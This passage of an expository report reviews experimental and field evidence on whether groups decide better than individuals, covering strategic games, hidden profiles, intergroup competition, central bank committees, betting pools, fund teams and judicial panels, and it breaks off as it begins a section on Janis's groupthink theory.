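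Cooper and Kagel applied the standard to a game between firms. An established firm has either high or low costs, with equal probability, and a rival does not know which. The firm chooses an output from 1 to 7. The rival sees the output and decides whether to enter the market, which is profitable only if the firm's costs are high. A firm that ignored the rival would choose 2 if its costs were high and 4 if they were low.

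In the easier version, a rival who cannot tell the two types apart does better by staying out, so a high-cost firm should choose an output of 4 and pass for a low-cost one. In the harder version, the rival's payoffs make entry worthwhile on average, so a low-cost firm has to show that its costs are low. It can do this by choosing 6, an output so large that a high-cost firm would be worse off copying it.

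Pairs of students, who discussed their moves by instant message, learned these strategies faster than students playing alone. In the easier version of the game, pairs had a modest lead and fell short of the "truth wins" standard. In the harder version, they met or beat it. At one stage they played strategically 88% of the time, compared with the 71% that the standard implied. Had they faced the same incentives as the individuals, however, the expected rate would have been about 63%. The gap between pairs and individuals was largest when players who had learned the easier version switched to the harder one. Individuals then did worse than beginners because they carried over old habits that no longer worked, while pairs did better than beginners.

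The pairs' messages help to explain this. Many pairs began by choosing the output that paid most in the table, without considering the rival. The important step came when one partner imagined being the rival and asked what a given output would suggest. Once one partner had said this, the other could see the point, and pairs kept reasoning this way in the new version.

Groups gain less when the answer depends on guessing how far ahead other people will think. In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50, so a player who thinks one step ahead picks 33. If everyone else also picks 33, the best pick is 22, and repeating the same reasoning leads to 15, then 10. Zero is the only number that everyone could pick without anyone wanting to change. But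 a player who picks zero straight away will usually lose. If the others average 30, the winning number is about 20, so a player does best by thinking only one step further than the others.

Kocher and Sutter (2005), in *The Decision Maker Matters*, had individuals and small groups play such a game repeatedly. Cooper and Kagel report that three-person groups picked about the same numbers as individuals in the first round. In later rounds, groups lowered their numbers faster, and they significantly outperformed individuals when playing against them. Kocher and Sutter concluded that groups learn faster but are not smarter in themselves. Learning faster helps little when a government makes a decision only once.

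"Truth wins" also doesn't help when nobody in the group knows the right answer. If p in the formula is close to zero, adding members hardly raises the group's chance of success. In an auction for something of unknown value, such as drilling rights, the bidder who overestimates it most tends to win and overpay. Almost everyone makes this mistake, including professionals. In experiments by Cox and Hayne that Cooper and Kagel review, groups of five avoided it no better than individuals, and in some versions did worse when they had more information.

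### Better for whom?

Charness and Sutter reviewed this work in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (2012) and concluded that groups come closer than individuals to the predictions of standard game theory, while individuals are more influenced by biases, limited reasoning and concern for others. The word "self-interested" in the title matters because standard game theory usually assumes that players want only their own payoff, so a group can match its predictions by reasoning better or by caring less about others.

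Ambrus and colleagues also ran a game in which the game-theoretic prediction is the worst joint outcome. Two players start with ten tokens each. The first may send tokens to the second, and the experimenter triples whatever is sent. The second may then send tokens back, which are also tripled. If both send ten, each ends with 30. But a purely selfish second player returns nothing, so a first player who foresees this sends nothing, and both end with ten. Groups in the second role returned less than their members had wanted to on average, again mostly because the middle member wanted to return less than that average.

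The dictator game, in which one side divides money and the other has no say, may be the version closest to government. Charness and Sutter's reading list describes an experiment in which groups of three gave almost 40% less than individuals. But in another dictator game, pairs gave about as much as individuals, and the more generous partner had more influence. In a game where an employer offers a wage and a worker chooses how hard to work, groups in the worker's role put in less effort than individuals when they used electronic chat and more when they met face to face.

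A ruling committee may be good at keeping its members in office and still be worse than one person at looking after everyone else. The people harmed by its decisions have no say in them, and nothing in the experiments suggests that clearer reasoning makes a group care about them. Rivals have no say either, and in prisoner's dilemmas between groups the same hard-headed reasoning can leave both sides poorer.

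### Facts that only one member knows

In most of these experiments every member sees the same information, whereas government ministers each know things that their colleagues do not. Pooling this knowledge ought to be the strongest reason for having a committee, but it is also the task at which groups fail most clearly.

Suppose three ministers must choose between a northern and a southern site for a port. All three know the same four facts in favour of the south. Six equally weighty facts favour the north, but each minister knows a different two. Each minister therefore knows four facts for the south and two for the north, even though the group as a whole knows six for the north. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a problem in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone.

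If the ministers vote at once, they choose the south unanimously. Talking first may not change their choice. Suppose each minister has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all three know then comes up 78% of the time, because any of them can mention it, while a fact known to only one comes up 40% of the time. On average, the discussion brings out about three points for the south and 2.4 for the north. Each minister ends up knowing an average of 3.6 points for the north, two of their own and 1.6 from colleagues, against four for the south. The north moves ahead on average only if ministers mention more than half of what they know.

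Garold Stasser and William Titus reported the first such experiment in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of groups picked the best candidate. When the researchers scattered his strengths among the members, fewer than a quarter did, even though each group still had all the information between them.

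Later experiments repeated the result. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies with more than 3,000 groups in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. They spent far more of their discussion on facts everyone already knew than on unshared facts, and groups that brought out more of the unshared facts made better decisions.

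This comparison is with a group whose members know all the facts, which few governments have. A single minister with one share of the facts would also have chosen the south. Hidden profiles therefore show groups failing to use their advantage over individuals, not deciding worse than one member would alone. The danger is the double counting Glaeser and Sunstein warned of, since three ministers who agree on the south are all relying on the same four facts.

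People can pool private information well if the task makes it obvious that they should. Bougheas and colleagues gave each student one private clue, correct two times in three, about whether an investment would pay. In groups of three, students readily shared their clues, and many adjusted their investments roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Those who could chat freely tended, if anything, to give too much weight to clues that contradicted their own. The students knew that each group member had exactly one clue and no reason to lie about it. Ministers, however, often don't know what their colleagues know, and may have good reasons to hide an embarrassing fact.

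### How much of this applies at the top

Groups do best in games that give fast, repeated feedback. Cooper and Kagel's beginners usually played 24 times, and after each round they saw what every firm had chosen and how its rival had replied. A cabinet that orders an invasion, by contrast, may wait years for the result and then disagree about how to interpret it.

Even so, some questions in a decision to invade have demonstrable answers. Someone can show that there are too few ships, or that two parts of the plan contradict each other. A leader who plans alone may also never ask how an opponent will interpret a move. Cooper and Kagel's results suggest that a second person helps work this out, especially when circumstances have changed and old habits no longer fit.

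It is a matter of judgment whether the objective is worth the deaths, and mostly also whether an untested enemy will give way. The lottery experiments suggest that a group deciding such questions will settle near the views of its middle members, which offers little protection if those members are reckless. A leader who appoints the committee can influence this by choosing members who are more cautious or more reckless.

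## Experiments in which groups face other groups

When a cabinet threatens a neighbour or orders a new weapon, the result depends partly on what another government does in reply. Psychologists study such situations with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or compete. Wildschut and Insko (2025), in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, used a version with these payoffs:

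| | B cooperates | B competes |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 60, B gets 60 | A gets 20, B gets 80 |
| A competes | A gets 80, B gets 20 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

Whatever B does, A earns 20 more by competing, and the same is true for B. But if both compete, each gets 40 instead of the 60 they would get if neither did. An arms race can work the same way. Each state feels safer with more weapons whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if neither built them.

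The usual experiment compares games between two individuals with games between two groups, often of three people each. The members of each group normally have to agree on a joint choice (Reinders Folmer, Wildschut and colleagues, 2017, *Coping with noise in social dilemmas*). Experimenters keep the payoffs per person the same for groups and individuals.

Groups compete more than individuals do, which psychologists call the discontinuity effect. In a 2025 experiment, 398 students at the University of Southampton each chose once whether to compete. When the two sides had equal power, 43% of individuals chose to compete, compared with 69% of group members. The group members sat alone and never talked to each other, but believed that a majority vote would decide their group's choice. If groups of three had really voted this way, a majority would have chosen to compete about 77% of the time.

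Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, reviewed 130 comparisons from 48 experiments and found that groups were generally more competitive than individuals. The gap was larger when group members decided jointly rather than separately, and when the conflict of interest was severe. It was also larger when participants could talk freely, so talking must have helped cooperation more between individuals than between groups. It was smaller when the experimenters programmed the opponent to answer each move in kind than when the opponent chose freely or always cooperated.

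Schopler, Insko and colleagues (2001), in *When groups are more competitive than individuals*, demonstrated the effect without a payoff table. Other researchers have found it in Dutch and Japanese samples as well as among American students, and in people's diaries of their daily interactions.

### Why groups compete more

A player may compete out of fear or greed. Out of fear, a player who expects the other side to compete can compete too and get 40, rather than cooperate and get 20. Out of greed, a player who expects the other side to cooperate can compete and get 80, rather than cooperate and get 60. Since the choice looks the same in both cases, experimenters also ask players what they expected and why they chose to compete.

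Wildschut and Insko found that group members expected worse of the other side than individuals did, and gave distrust as a reason more often. The largest difference, though, was in the wish to earn more than the other side. When the two sides had equal power, group members rated this reason 4.41 on a seven-point scale and individuals rated it 3.45. This wish statistically accounted for part of the gap in competition between groups and individuals. But the students gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been explaining a choice they had made for other reasons.

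Several theories try to explain why people would be greedier in groups. Members can encourage each other to make a selfish choice that each might be ashamed to make alone. They can also hide in the group, since the other side cannot tell who wanted to compete. Or they may feel that they owe it to their colleagues to win, and use this to justify being ruthless.

The Southampton students competed more in groups even though they could not encourage each other, so encouragement cannot be the only cause. It may still add to the effect, because the gap between groups and individuals is larger when members decide jointly. Hiding from blame does not fully explain the gap either. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, 2015) reports a larger gap when members expected to answer to their own group.

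People may compete because they are in a group or because they are facing one. *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group* (2007) reports an experiment that separated these two causes. Three people played against what they believed were three others, and the experimenters varied whether each side had to decide by majority vote. Players competed less when neither side voted than in the other three conditions combined. They competed most when both sides voted, and about equally when only their own side voted and when only the other side did. If this carries over to governments, a sole ruler would compete more with a neighbour run by a committee than with one run by another sole ruler.

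### When the gap disappears

In the prisoner's dilemma, competing is the better choice whatever the other side does, but this is not true of many conflicts. If the two 40s in the table became zeros, the game would be Chicken, in which competing is the better choice only if the other side gives way. It is named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Wolf, Insko and colleagues (2008), in *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity in the domain of correspondent outcomes*, found that groups competed more than individuals in both games.

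They found no significant gap between groups and individuals in two other games, Leader and Battle of the Sexes, in which both sides gain by coordinating but disagree about who should gain more. Groups and individuals both solved this by taking turns. The players still saw themselves as two groups, so seeing the opponent as another group is not enough to make people compete.

In a second experiment, Wolf and colleagues compared two versions of Chicken and found that groups competed no more than individuals when mutual competition left both sides with very little. They likened this situation to mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that nuclear powers will not attack each other because both would be destroyed. Groups cared about coming out ahead, but less so when they stood to lose too much. This is only partly reassuring, because individuals may still compete sometimes.

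Repeating the game can also change which choice earns more. Suppose B cooperates in the first round and then copies A's previous move, a strategy called tit-for-tat. If A always competes, A gets 80 in the first round and 40 in each later one. Over two rounds that totals 120, the same as A would earn by cooperating throughout. Over three rounds it totals 160, while cooperating would earn 180. A player who thinks far enough ahead should therefore cooperate out of self-interest.

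*Better to be safe than to be sorry* (Lodewijkx, Rabbie and Visser, 2006) argues for a "cautious reciprocation" model, in which groups care more than individuals about long-term gain and fear retaliation more, so they respond more strongly to the situation. The gap in competitiveness between groups and individuals should therefore shrink or vanish when players expect a long relationship, when the opponent reciprocates, when the rewards favour cooperation, or when players move in turn. The model fits the evidence that groups are better than individuals at strategic reasoning. *Is there a discontinuity or a reciprocity effect in cooperation and competition* (Rabbie, 1998) had gone further, proposing that groups would pursue lasting cooperation more than individuals would, given the right kind of opponent.

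The 2003 review supports part of this reply, since it found a smaller gap against opponents who reciprocate. The experiment by Reinders Folmer and colleagues also supports it, but shows how easily such cooperation can break down. In each of 35 rounds, 294 students in Amsterdam decided how many of ten coins to give to another player, for whom each coin was worth twice as much. Some students played for themselves and others represented a university team. The other player was really a computer program that gave six coins at first and then matched whatever the student had last given.

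For half the students, the computer removed three coins from a gift every fourth round, alternating between the two sides. The giver knew when this happened, but the recipient did not. The table shows the average number of coins students chose to give after the first round.

| | Individuals | Representatives |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 6.13 | 6.15 |
| With errors | 5.81 | 4.96 |
| With errors, just after the other side's gift had shrunk | 5.39 | 4.29 |

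Without errors, representatives cooperated as much as individuals. This supports Lodewijkx and colleagues but not Rabbie's stronger claim, which would require representatives to cooperate more. Errors significantly reduced cooperation only among representatives. Their reaction was clearest when they had received less than the other side meant to give, and less distinctive when the computer had reduced their own gift. This suggests distrust more than unwillingness to make amends. Individuals were more likely to think well of the other player, which helped them overlook a disappointing gift.

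Unlike whole groups, however, representatives decide alone, without colleagues to encourage them or to hide behind. This may be another reason they cooperated so well when there were no errors.

Players might also cooperate more if they thought harder about how the other side would respond. *Reducing intergroup conflict through the consideration of future consequences* describes a direct way to encourage this, by asking players to predict how their first choice will affect their opponent's next one. Imagining the rival's view helped Cooper and Kagel's pairs of students play well. In *War and Peace*, Cohen and Insko (2008) discuss three other possible ways to reduce conflict between groups: independent leadership, empathy with the other side, and coordination.

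### How groups judge a foreign rival

Leaders also have to interpret what a rival has done or offered. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested whether groups correct three common errors of judgment that can make war more likely. The three experiments had nearly 4,000 participants in all.

One error is taking more risk to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A leader who is losing a war may escalate because a small chance of recovering everything seems better than a certain but limited defeat. Another is assuming that harm was intended, as when a government treats a pilot's navigational mistake as a provocation. The last is valuing an offer less because a rival made it. A government may reject an enemy's ceasefire plan that it would have accepted from a mediator.

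Groups were as prone to all three errors as individuals were. Hierarchical groups, like a ruler with advisers, did not differ significantly from flat ones, like a ruling committee. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Members' experience did not help much either.

These results count against relying on a committee to correct such errors, but they do not favour giving power to one person, who would make the same errors. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (*Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call*, 2022) that the work challenges the idea of groups as a cure-all. Joshua Kertzer applied it to the invasion of Ukraine. He suggested that President Putin might take greater risks after early setbacks and that group deliberation was unlikely to restrain him. That is a reasonable prediction from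 the experiment on losses, but the experiment did not include advisers who depended on a ruler for their careers or safety.

Groups were no more hawkish than individuals here, although they compete more than individuals in the prisoner's dilemma. This may be because a person playing the prisoner's dilemma alone usually plays for themselves, while a person deciding a foreign-policy problem alone still decides for a country. Acting for others may be enough to make people less cooperative. In the Amsterdam experiment, representatives gave fewer coins than individuals in the first round, before they had any experience of the other side, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

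This matters for comparing forms of government, because a dictator also acts for a state. The discontinuity effect shows that groups treat each other more harshly than private individuals do. It does not show that a state would be more aggressive if led by a committee than by one person, and the foreign-policy experiments suggest that the difference might be small.

### Rivals that are each led by a committee

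If two states, or two laboratories racing to develop the same technology, are each led by a committee, the experiments give little reason to expect the committees to restrain the rivalry. Each committee is likely to distrust the other and want to stay ahead, and its members may feel that loyalty requires them to press every advantage. Cooperation is more likely if both sides would suffer badly from a clash, expect to deal with each other for years, and can clearly see what the other has done.

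Real rivals often lack that last advantage. A government may mistake an exercise for preparations to attack, and a laboratory may hear only rumours about a competitor's progress. Strict reciprocity then turns one misunderstanding into a series of reprisals. Reinders Folmer and colleagues recommend generosity, giving back somewhat more cooperation than one has received. A committee that distrusts its rival may find this hard to approve, and a hostile rival could exploit it.

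Unequal power increases competition. Wildschut and Insko also had students play games in which one side had more control over the other's payoff or over its own. The stronger side competed 80% of the time and the weaker side 65%. When the stronger side's advantage was control over the other's payoff, 84% of individuals and 87% of group members competed. Across all the unequal games, the average gap between individuals and groups was about seven percentage points, compared with 26 when power was equal, although the difference between those two gaps could have been due to chance. For a state or laboratory that is far ahead, that advantage may therefore matter more than whether one person or several are in charge.

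The inference from students to governments is weakest where behaviour depends most on the situation. The Southampton students, mostly women aged about 19, made one choice and could not talk to the other side, whereas governments negotiate and can retaliate for decades. The Amsterdam students played for tickets in a raffle for a €15 book token. Higher stakes could make leaders more careful about retaliation, but also more afraid to trust a rival. Members of a real committee may also have risen to power by defeating rivals, and may share a history with their opponents that experimenters cannot assign at random.

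## Monetary policy committees and other groups whose decisions can be scored

Central banks are among the few powerful bodies whose decisions researchers can score. Most have a clear goal, usually low and steady inflation, and they decide on interest rates many times a year. Some leave the decision to one person and others to a committee. In Britain, the finance minister, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, set interest rates alone until May 1997, and a nine-member committee at the Bank of England has set them since.

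Comparing Britain before and after 1997 would prove little, because much else changed too. A cleaner test would give the same people the same kind of problem, alone and in a group. The economist Alan Blinder became interested in this while vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, where he came to think of committees as slow and inclined to compromise. Blinder and Morgan (2000) ran the test on students in *Are Two Heads Better than One?*, which has the same title as Cooper and Kagel's paper.

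### The urn experiment

Blinder and Morgan held 20 sessions with five students each, mostly Princeton undergraduates. A computer simulated an urn with equal numbers of blue and red balls. Just before one of the first ten draws, chosen at random, the mix changed to 70% of one colour and 30% of the other. Students drew as many balls as they liked, up to 40, and then guessed which colour had become more common. A central bank faces a similar problem because economic figures arrive one by one and it must decide when it has seen enough to act.

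The score for a round was

S = 40 + 60C − |L|,

where C is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, and L is the number of draws between the change and the guess. If the mix changed on the eighth draw and a student guessed correctly after the fifteenth, the score was 40 + 60 − 7 = 93. A wrong guess at that point scored 33. Guessing before the change also cost a point per draw.

Each student played two blocks of 30 rounds in the group, with ten rounds alone before, between and after them. Groups decided by majority in one block and unanimously in the other. Blinder and Morgan then ran a second experiment, an interest-rate game described below. The table gives the results of both experiments.

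| | Alone | In groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Urn: average score | 83.7 | 86.8 |
| Urn: correct guesses | 84.3% | 89.3% |
| Urn: average delay | 6.40 draws | 6.60 draws |
| Interest rates: average score | 85.3 | 88.3 |
| Interest rates: standard deviation of scores | 10.1 | 4.7 |
| Interest rates: first move in the right direction | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Interest rates: average delay | 2.45 quarters | 2.30 quarters |

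In the urn experiment, groups made five more correct guesses per hundred than lone players. At 60 points per correct guess, that is worth three points a round, which explains nearly all of the groups' lead. The best possible strategy would have averaged at most 89.25 points, and the groups' average was more than halfway from the lone players' average to that maximum. Some of the lead reflected practice, though. When Blinder and Morgan left out the first ten rounds of each kind of play, the gap in accuracy shrank from five percentage points to 2.9.

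The groups also did worse than independent voters would have. If five people are each right 84.3% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 97% of the time. The groups were right 89.3% of the time, probably because all five members watched the same draws and were misled by the same unlucky runs of balls.

The difference in delay was not statistically significant, which surprised Blinder and Morgan. They measured delay in draws, meaning how much information people wanted before deciding. They did not time the discussions, though they were sure that groups took longer. The extra time hardly matters for a central bank that meets every few weeks, but it could matter a great deal to a cabinet responding to a missile attack.

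Groups that needed unanimity guessed correctly 89.5% of the time, compared with 89.2% for groups that needed a majority, and they needed slightly fewer draws. Unanimity is far more restrictive in Sah and Stiglitz's model, where members stick to their own judgments. In the experiment, once three or four students agreed, the others usually went along immediately. A unanimity rule therefore protects against a bad majority only if someone is willing to keep disagreeing.

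### Setting interest rates in a laboratory

The second experiment used another 20 groups of five, this time students who had taken a course in macroeconomics. They ran a simulated economy for 20 quarters, choosing an interest rate each quarter to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2%. They started each quarter with 100 points and lost one for every tenth of a percentage point that unemployment or inflation was off target, so a quarter with unemployment off by 0.5 points and inflation off by 0.7 points scored 88. They also lost ten points in any quarter in which they changed the interest rate.

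At some point in the first ten quarters, demand rose or fell permanently. Random noise partly hid the change, and mistakes compounded. If demand rose and the players left the interest rate unchanged, inflation rose gradually. This lowered the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation), which stimulated the economy further.

Again, groups scored about three points more than individuals and were no slower. They also had far fewer disastrous scores, so the standard deviation of their scores was less than half that of individuals. Individuals' scores varied most in the first ten rounds, before the players had worked in a group, so inexperience accounts for some of this difference.

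Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), in *Committees Versus Individuals*, repeated the experiment with 170 students at the London School of Economics, in 34 committees of five. Their scoring was harsher, so a bad player could finish far below zero. Committees averaged 68 points and individuals 41. The individual average includes early rounds, when beginners did badly, so a fairer comparison is with the 51 points individuals averaged at the end, after playing in committees.

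In the London experiment, each member typed in an interest rate and the computer adopted the middle one, so the experiment could include committees that never spoke. Committees that could talk scored 67 and silent ones scored 69, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members of silent committees could still see one another's votes, so they may have learned from them.

Committees did better partly because taking the middle vote excludes extreme proposals. But they also scored about 13 points more than their middle-ranking player did when playing alone at the end. Lombardelli and colleagues attributed this extra gain to members pooling their judgment. They may be right, but a simpler explanation is that members make mistakes at different times and taking the middle vote removes each one, so a committee could outscore its middle-ranking player even if nobody learned anything.

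The committees were also steadier. The researchers compared how much players moved interest rates with how much a near-optimal rule would have moved them, and found that 92% of individuals moved rates too much, but only 9% of committees did. In this task, then, groups were more cautious than individuals in the ordinary sense of making smaller adjustments, and this caution improved their results.

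### Leaders who made no difference

Every real monetary policy committee has a leader, but these student groups had none. Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, therefore put 252 Berkeley students in groups of four or eight and gave about half the groups a leader. The leader was the student who had scored highest when working alone, and controlled the mouse, broke ties and earned double points.

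Groups again beat individuals, by 86.6 points to 81.1, but having a leader didn't help. Groups of four improved on their members' earlier scores by 8.6 points with a leader and 8.7 without one, and groups of eight by 10.2 and 10.3. The leaders were better players, since those who did well alone at the start tended to do well alone at the end. Yet the average skill of the members predicted a group's score better than the leader's skill did.

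After allowing for ability, groups of eight scored only about 1.3 points more than groups of four. The larger groups changed the interest rate a little less often, so they incurred fewer of the ten-point penalties.

Blinder and Morgan are cautious about their result on leaders. The leaders had 90 minutes to earn respect, everyone in the group wanted the same thing, and the game had no crises. A head of government can set the agenda, promote allies and dismiss critics, and colleagues may disagree about the government's goals. The experiment gives a reason to doubt that a group needs its cleverest member in charge, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a powerful leader.

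### Committee size and inflation

If committees in central banks pool judgment as the student groups did, countries that use larger ones might be expected to control inflation better, at least up to a point. Berger and Nitsch (2010), in *Too Many Cooks?*, tested this with records from 33 central banks between 1960 and 2006. In simplified form, their equation was

inflation next year = a + b₁N + b₂N² + other factors,

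where N is the number of committee members. If b₁ is negative and b₂ positive, predicted inflation first falls as the committee grows and then rises, with its lowest point at N = −b₁/(2b₂). Berger and Nitsch found this U shape, with the lowest inflation at about five to nine members. The variability of inflation followed a similar pattern.

The other factors include a constant for each country and another for each year. These remove the effects of lasting differences between countries, such as a national dislike of inflation, and of worldwide events such as an oil shock. But they also mean that the result depends on countries that changed the size of their committees, and most countries seldom did. Brazil cut its committee from as many as 26 members to nine as part of a wider reform of its central bank. The estimated best size also depends on the data used. Berger and Nitsch put it at seven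 to ten members in an earlier draft, which used data only up to 2000.

*Monetary policy committee size and inflation volatility* (Erhart, Lehment and Vasquez Paz, 2010) compared 75 countries between 2000 and 2005 and found that inflation strayed further from its own trend in countries whose committees had fewer than five members. The paper estimated that if inflation typically strayed by one percentage point under a five-member committee, it would stray by about 1.9 points under a smaller one. Having more than five members brought no improvement. Sibert's *Central Banking by Committee*, a review of research on groups, similarly concluded that the ideal committee may not have many more than five members. Real committees are often larger. Those at central banks with an inflation target averaged 9.5 people in 2024, according to Central Banking's *MPCs largest in inflation-targeting central banks*.

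The evidence against very small committees is thin. Berger and Nitsch point out that only eight of the 75 countries had committees with fewer than five members, and that most of those countries were small. The estimate is barely statistically significant, and it narrowly misses significance on the stricter two-sided test. Erhart and colleagues also compared inflation volatility in countries with a single decider and countries with committees, the comparison closest to the question of one ruler or several. They found no significant difference, but with so few single-decider countries, the test could easily have missed a real one.

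### Committees with a dominant chair

Counting members can also be misleading, because on some committees one member has more influence than the rest. Blinder and Morgan write that Alan Greenspan, as chairman of the Federal Reserve, came close to dictating its committee's decisions. His predecessor, Paul Volcker, was famous for his dominance. They also cite Chappell, McGregor and Vermilyea, who estimated statistically that the views of Arthur Burns, chairman for most of the 1970s, carried about as much weight as those of all the other members combined. By contrast, Mervyn King, as governor of the Bank of England, let its committee outvote him, partly to show that the members could overrule the governor.

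The averaging formula from the start of the report shows roughly how much accuracy is lost to such dominance. Suppose that 12 members make independent errors and that the decision is a weighted average of their views. With equal weights, the standard deviation of the committee's error is 0.29 times that of one member. If the chair has half the weight and the other 11 share the rest, it is 0.52 times, about the same as for a committee of four equals. The other members therefore still make the decision more accurate when the chair dominates, provided that they form their own views instead of guessing the chair's.

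Researchers who rely on legal rules cannot see this difference. Berger and Nitsch found that the law rarely gave the decision to one person, whereas Blinder had described one-man rule as the old norm. They suggest that he was thinking of governors who dominated committees that existed in law. Central Banking's *Roughly 40% of central banks lack a monetary policy committee* reports that, in a 2026 survey, 38.5% of jurisdictions had no such committee, but 95.4% of respondents had a governing board. A country without a monetary policy committee may therefore still have a group making its decisions.

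### Why inflation is an imperfect score

Berger and Nitsch report from earlier work that committees tend to be larger in big countries, in strong democracies and where the central bank is independent of the government. Any of these factors could also affect inflation, which makes the effect of the committee itself hard to isolate. In Britain, for example, the government created the committee and gave it control of interest rates at the same time, in May 1997. Any improvement in inflation afterwards could have come from having nine people decide, or from those people not having to win elections.

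Independence probably matters in its own right. The Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026) describes research that compared conditions before and after central bank reforms in 155 countries over 50 years and concluded that independence contributes to stable prices. Berger and Nitsch collected data on independence to control for it, but no index of independence captures everything that changes in a reform. High inflation may also prompt a government to redesign its central bank, so the committee's design may be a result of inflation as well as a cause.

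The experiments therefore support the claim that groups set interest rates well more strongly than the national records do. The records mainly suggest that very large committees bring no further benefit and may do some harm.

### Bets on melting ice

Some groups leave records that make their decisions easy to compare with those of individuals. Each spring, people in Alaska bet on the minute when the ice on the Tanana River will break up. Adams and Ferreira (2010), in *Moderation in Groups*, analysed 290,051 guesses from 2002, when a ticket cost $2 and the jackpot was $304,000. They used the names on the tickets to tell individuals from betting pools, such as "Fat Freddie's 2 p.m. Coffee Club".

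Pools and individuals both guessed 4 May on average, so there was no meaningful shift towards earlier or later dates. But pools' guesses were less extreme. Their standard deviation was 5.94 days, compared with 6.84 for individuals, and individuals were nearly twice as likely to pick a date earlier or later than any on record. About 6% of guesses from both pools and individuals named the right day, 7 May.

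Pool bets may have been more moderate because members compromised, which Adams and Ferreira call the compromise effect, or because people with odd hunches stayed out of pools, which they call the membership effect. To separate the two, they found 351 people who seemed to bet both alone and in a pool. Their guesses had a standard deviation of about 6.7 days alone and 6.3 days in pools. That gap is roughly half the gap in the full sample, so differences in who joins pools explain some of the moderation but not all of it. Even these people could have kept their strangest guesses for their own tickets, which would make the pools' bets more moderate without anyone changing their mind.

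### Fund managers and chief executives

Bär, Kempf and Ruenzi, in *Is a Team Different from the Sum of its Parts?*, used data from 1994 to 2003 to compare American share funds run by one manager with those run by a team. They used four measures of how far each fund's strategy was from the average for similar funds, including how heavily it favoured small companies or shares that had recently risen. Teams were closer to the average on all four, by about 9% to 15%. Teams also spread their money more evenly across industries.

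Teams' results were also less extreme. Funds with one manager made up about 66% of funds with middling returns, but about 75% of the top 1% and 74% of the bottom 1%. From their data, Bär and colleagues conclude that opinions in a team average out, and they reject the idea that groups shift to extremes.

Patel and Sarkissian (2017), in *To Group or Not to Group?*, cast doubt on some details of the earlier study. They checked 100 funds against official filings and found that the study's database classified only 77% of them correctly as having one manager or several. Using a more accurate source covering 1992 to 2010, they found that teams earned roughly 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year more than single managers, after adjusting for risk. Teams' total risk was similar, but they had less of the risk that comes from a fund's individual bets rather than from the market or a common style, which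 is consistent with the earlier evidence that teams make fewer eccentric bets. But teams also put more of their money into some of the largest sectors, which contradicts the earlier finding about industries.

Companies show a related pattern. Adams and Ferreira cite a 2005 study they wrote with Almeida, which found that share returns vary more at firms with powerful chief executives. Where the chief executive has less discretion, decisions more clearly reflect agreement among the top managers. This does not show that powerful executives decide worse, because a wider range of results includes successes as well as failures. But a wider range is in itself bad for citizens, who cannot spread their risk over many governments as shareholders can over many firms.

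### Judges who amplify one another

The evidence from courts is different. American federal appeals courts usually hear cases in panels of three judges, assigned more or less at random, so researchers can compare how similar judges vote when they sit with different colleagues. Sunstein, Schkade and colleagues made this comparison in *Are Judges Political?* (2006), using the appointing president's party as a rough guide to each judge's ideology.

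In many disputed areas of law, including sex discrimination and environmental regulation, Republican appointees voted more conservatively, and Democratic appointees more liberally, when both colleagues were appointees of their own party. A single colleague appointed by the other party made their votes more moderate. On abortion and the death penalty, however, judges voted much the same way whoever sat with them, perhaps because their convictions were too firm for colleagues to change.

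Individual judges voted differently depending on who sat with them, so the arithmetic of majority voting cannot explain this. Like-minded judges may have given each other new arguments for the same side, or felt safer going further when nobody would object. A lone judge from the other party can also threaten to write a dissent exposing a weak argument, which gives the majority a reason to moderate its ruling.

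Betting pools and fund teams lack most of the conditions for this kind of amplification. Group polarization requires members who start on the same side, and a disagreement between 1 May and 8 May has no obvious side. Outside standards also restrain bettors and fund managers. The ice tickets come with a list of past break-up dates, and managers whose fund strays far from its rivals soon have visible results to explain. Members can compromise on a date or the size of an investment by choosing a value in between, whereas a judge usually has to rule for one party. Bettors who dislike the pool's guess can also buy another ticket, an option unavailable to judges, who cannot leave a panel to decide the case alone.

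The fund study therefore does not refute the experiments on polarization, although Bär and colleagues suggest it does. They compared teams with other people who managed money alone, and had no record of what each team member wanted before the discussion. Under either theory, mixed teams should become more moderate. The appeals courts are more informative because the same judges, doing the same task under the same rules, are moderate on a mixed panel and more extreme on a uniform one.

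## Groupthink: Janis's theory and the tests of it

Appeals judges vote differently among like-minded colleagues, but their votes don't show what they said to one another in private. The psychologist Irving Janis thought that histories and memoirs could show what presidents and their advisers said in private. In 1971 he called the harmful striving for agreement he found there "groupthink". He chose the word to recall "doublethink", from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and meant it to sound unpleasant, as Aldag and Fuller (1993) note in *Beyond Fiasco*.

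### The causal chain

Janis started from what stress does to one person. Someone who faces a frightening choice and sees no good way out may stop looking for one. They skim over warnings, forget awkward facts and collect reasons for the plan they already have. Janis and the psychologist Leon Mann called this defensive avoidance, and treated groupthink as the collective form of it. In their model, each stage leads to the next:

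| Stage | What it includes |
|---|---|
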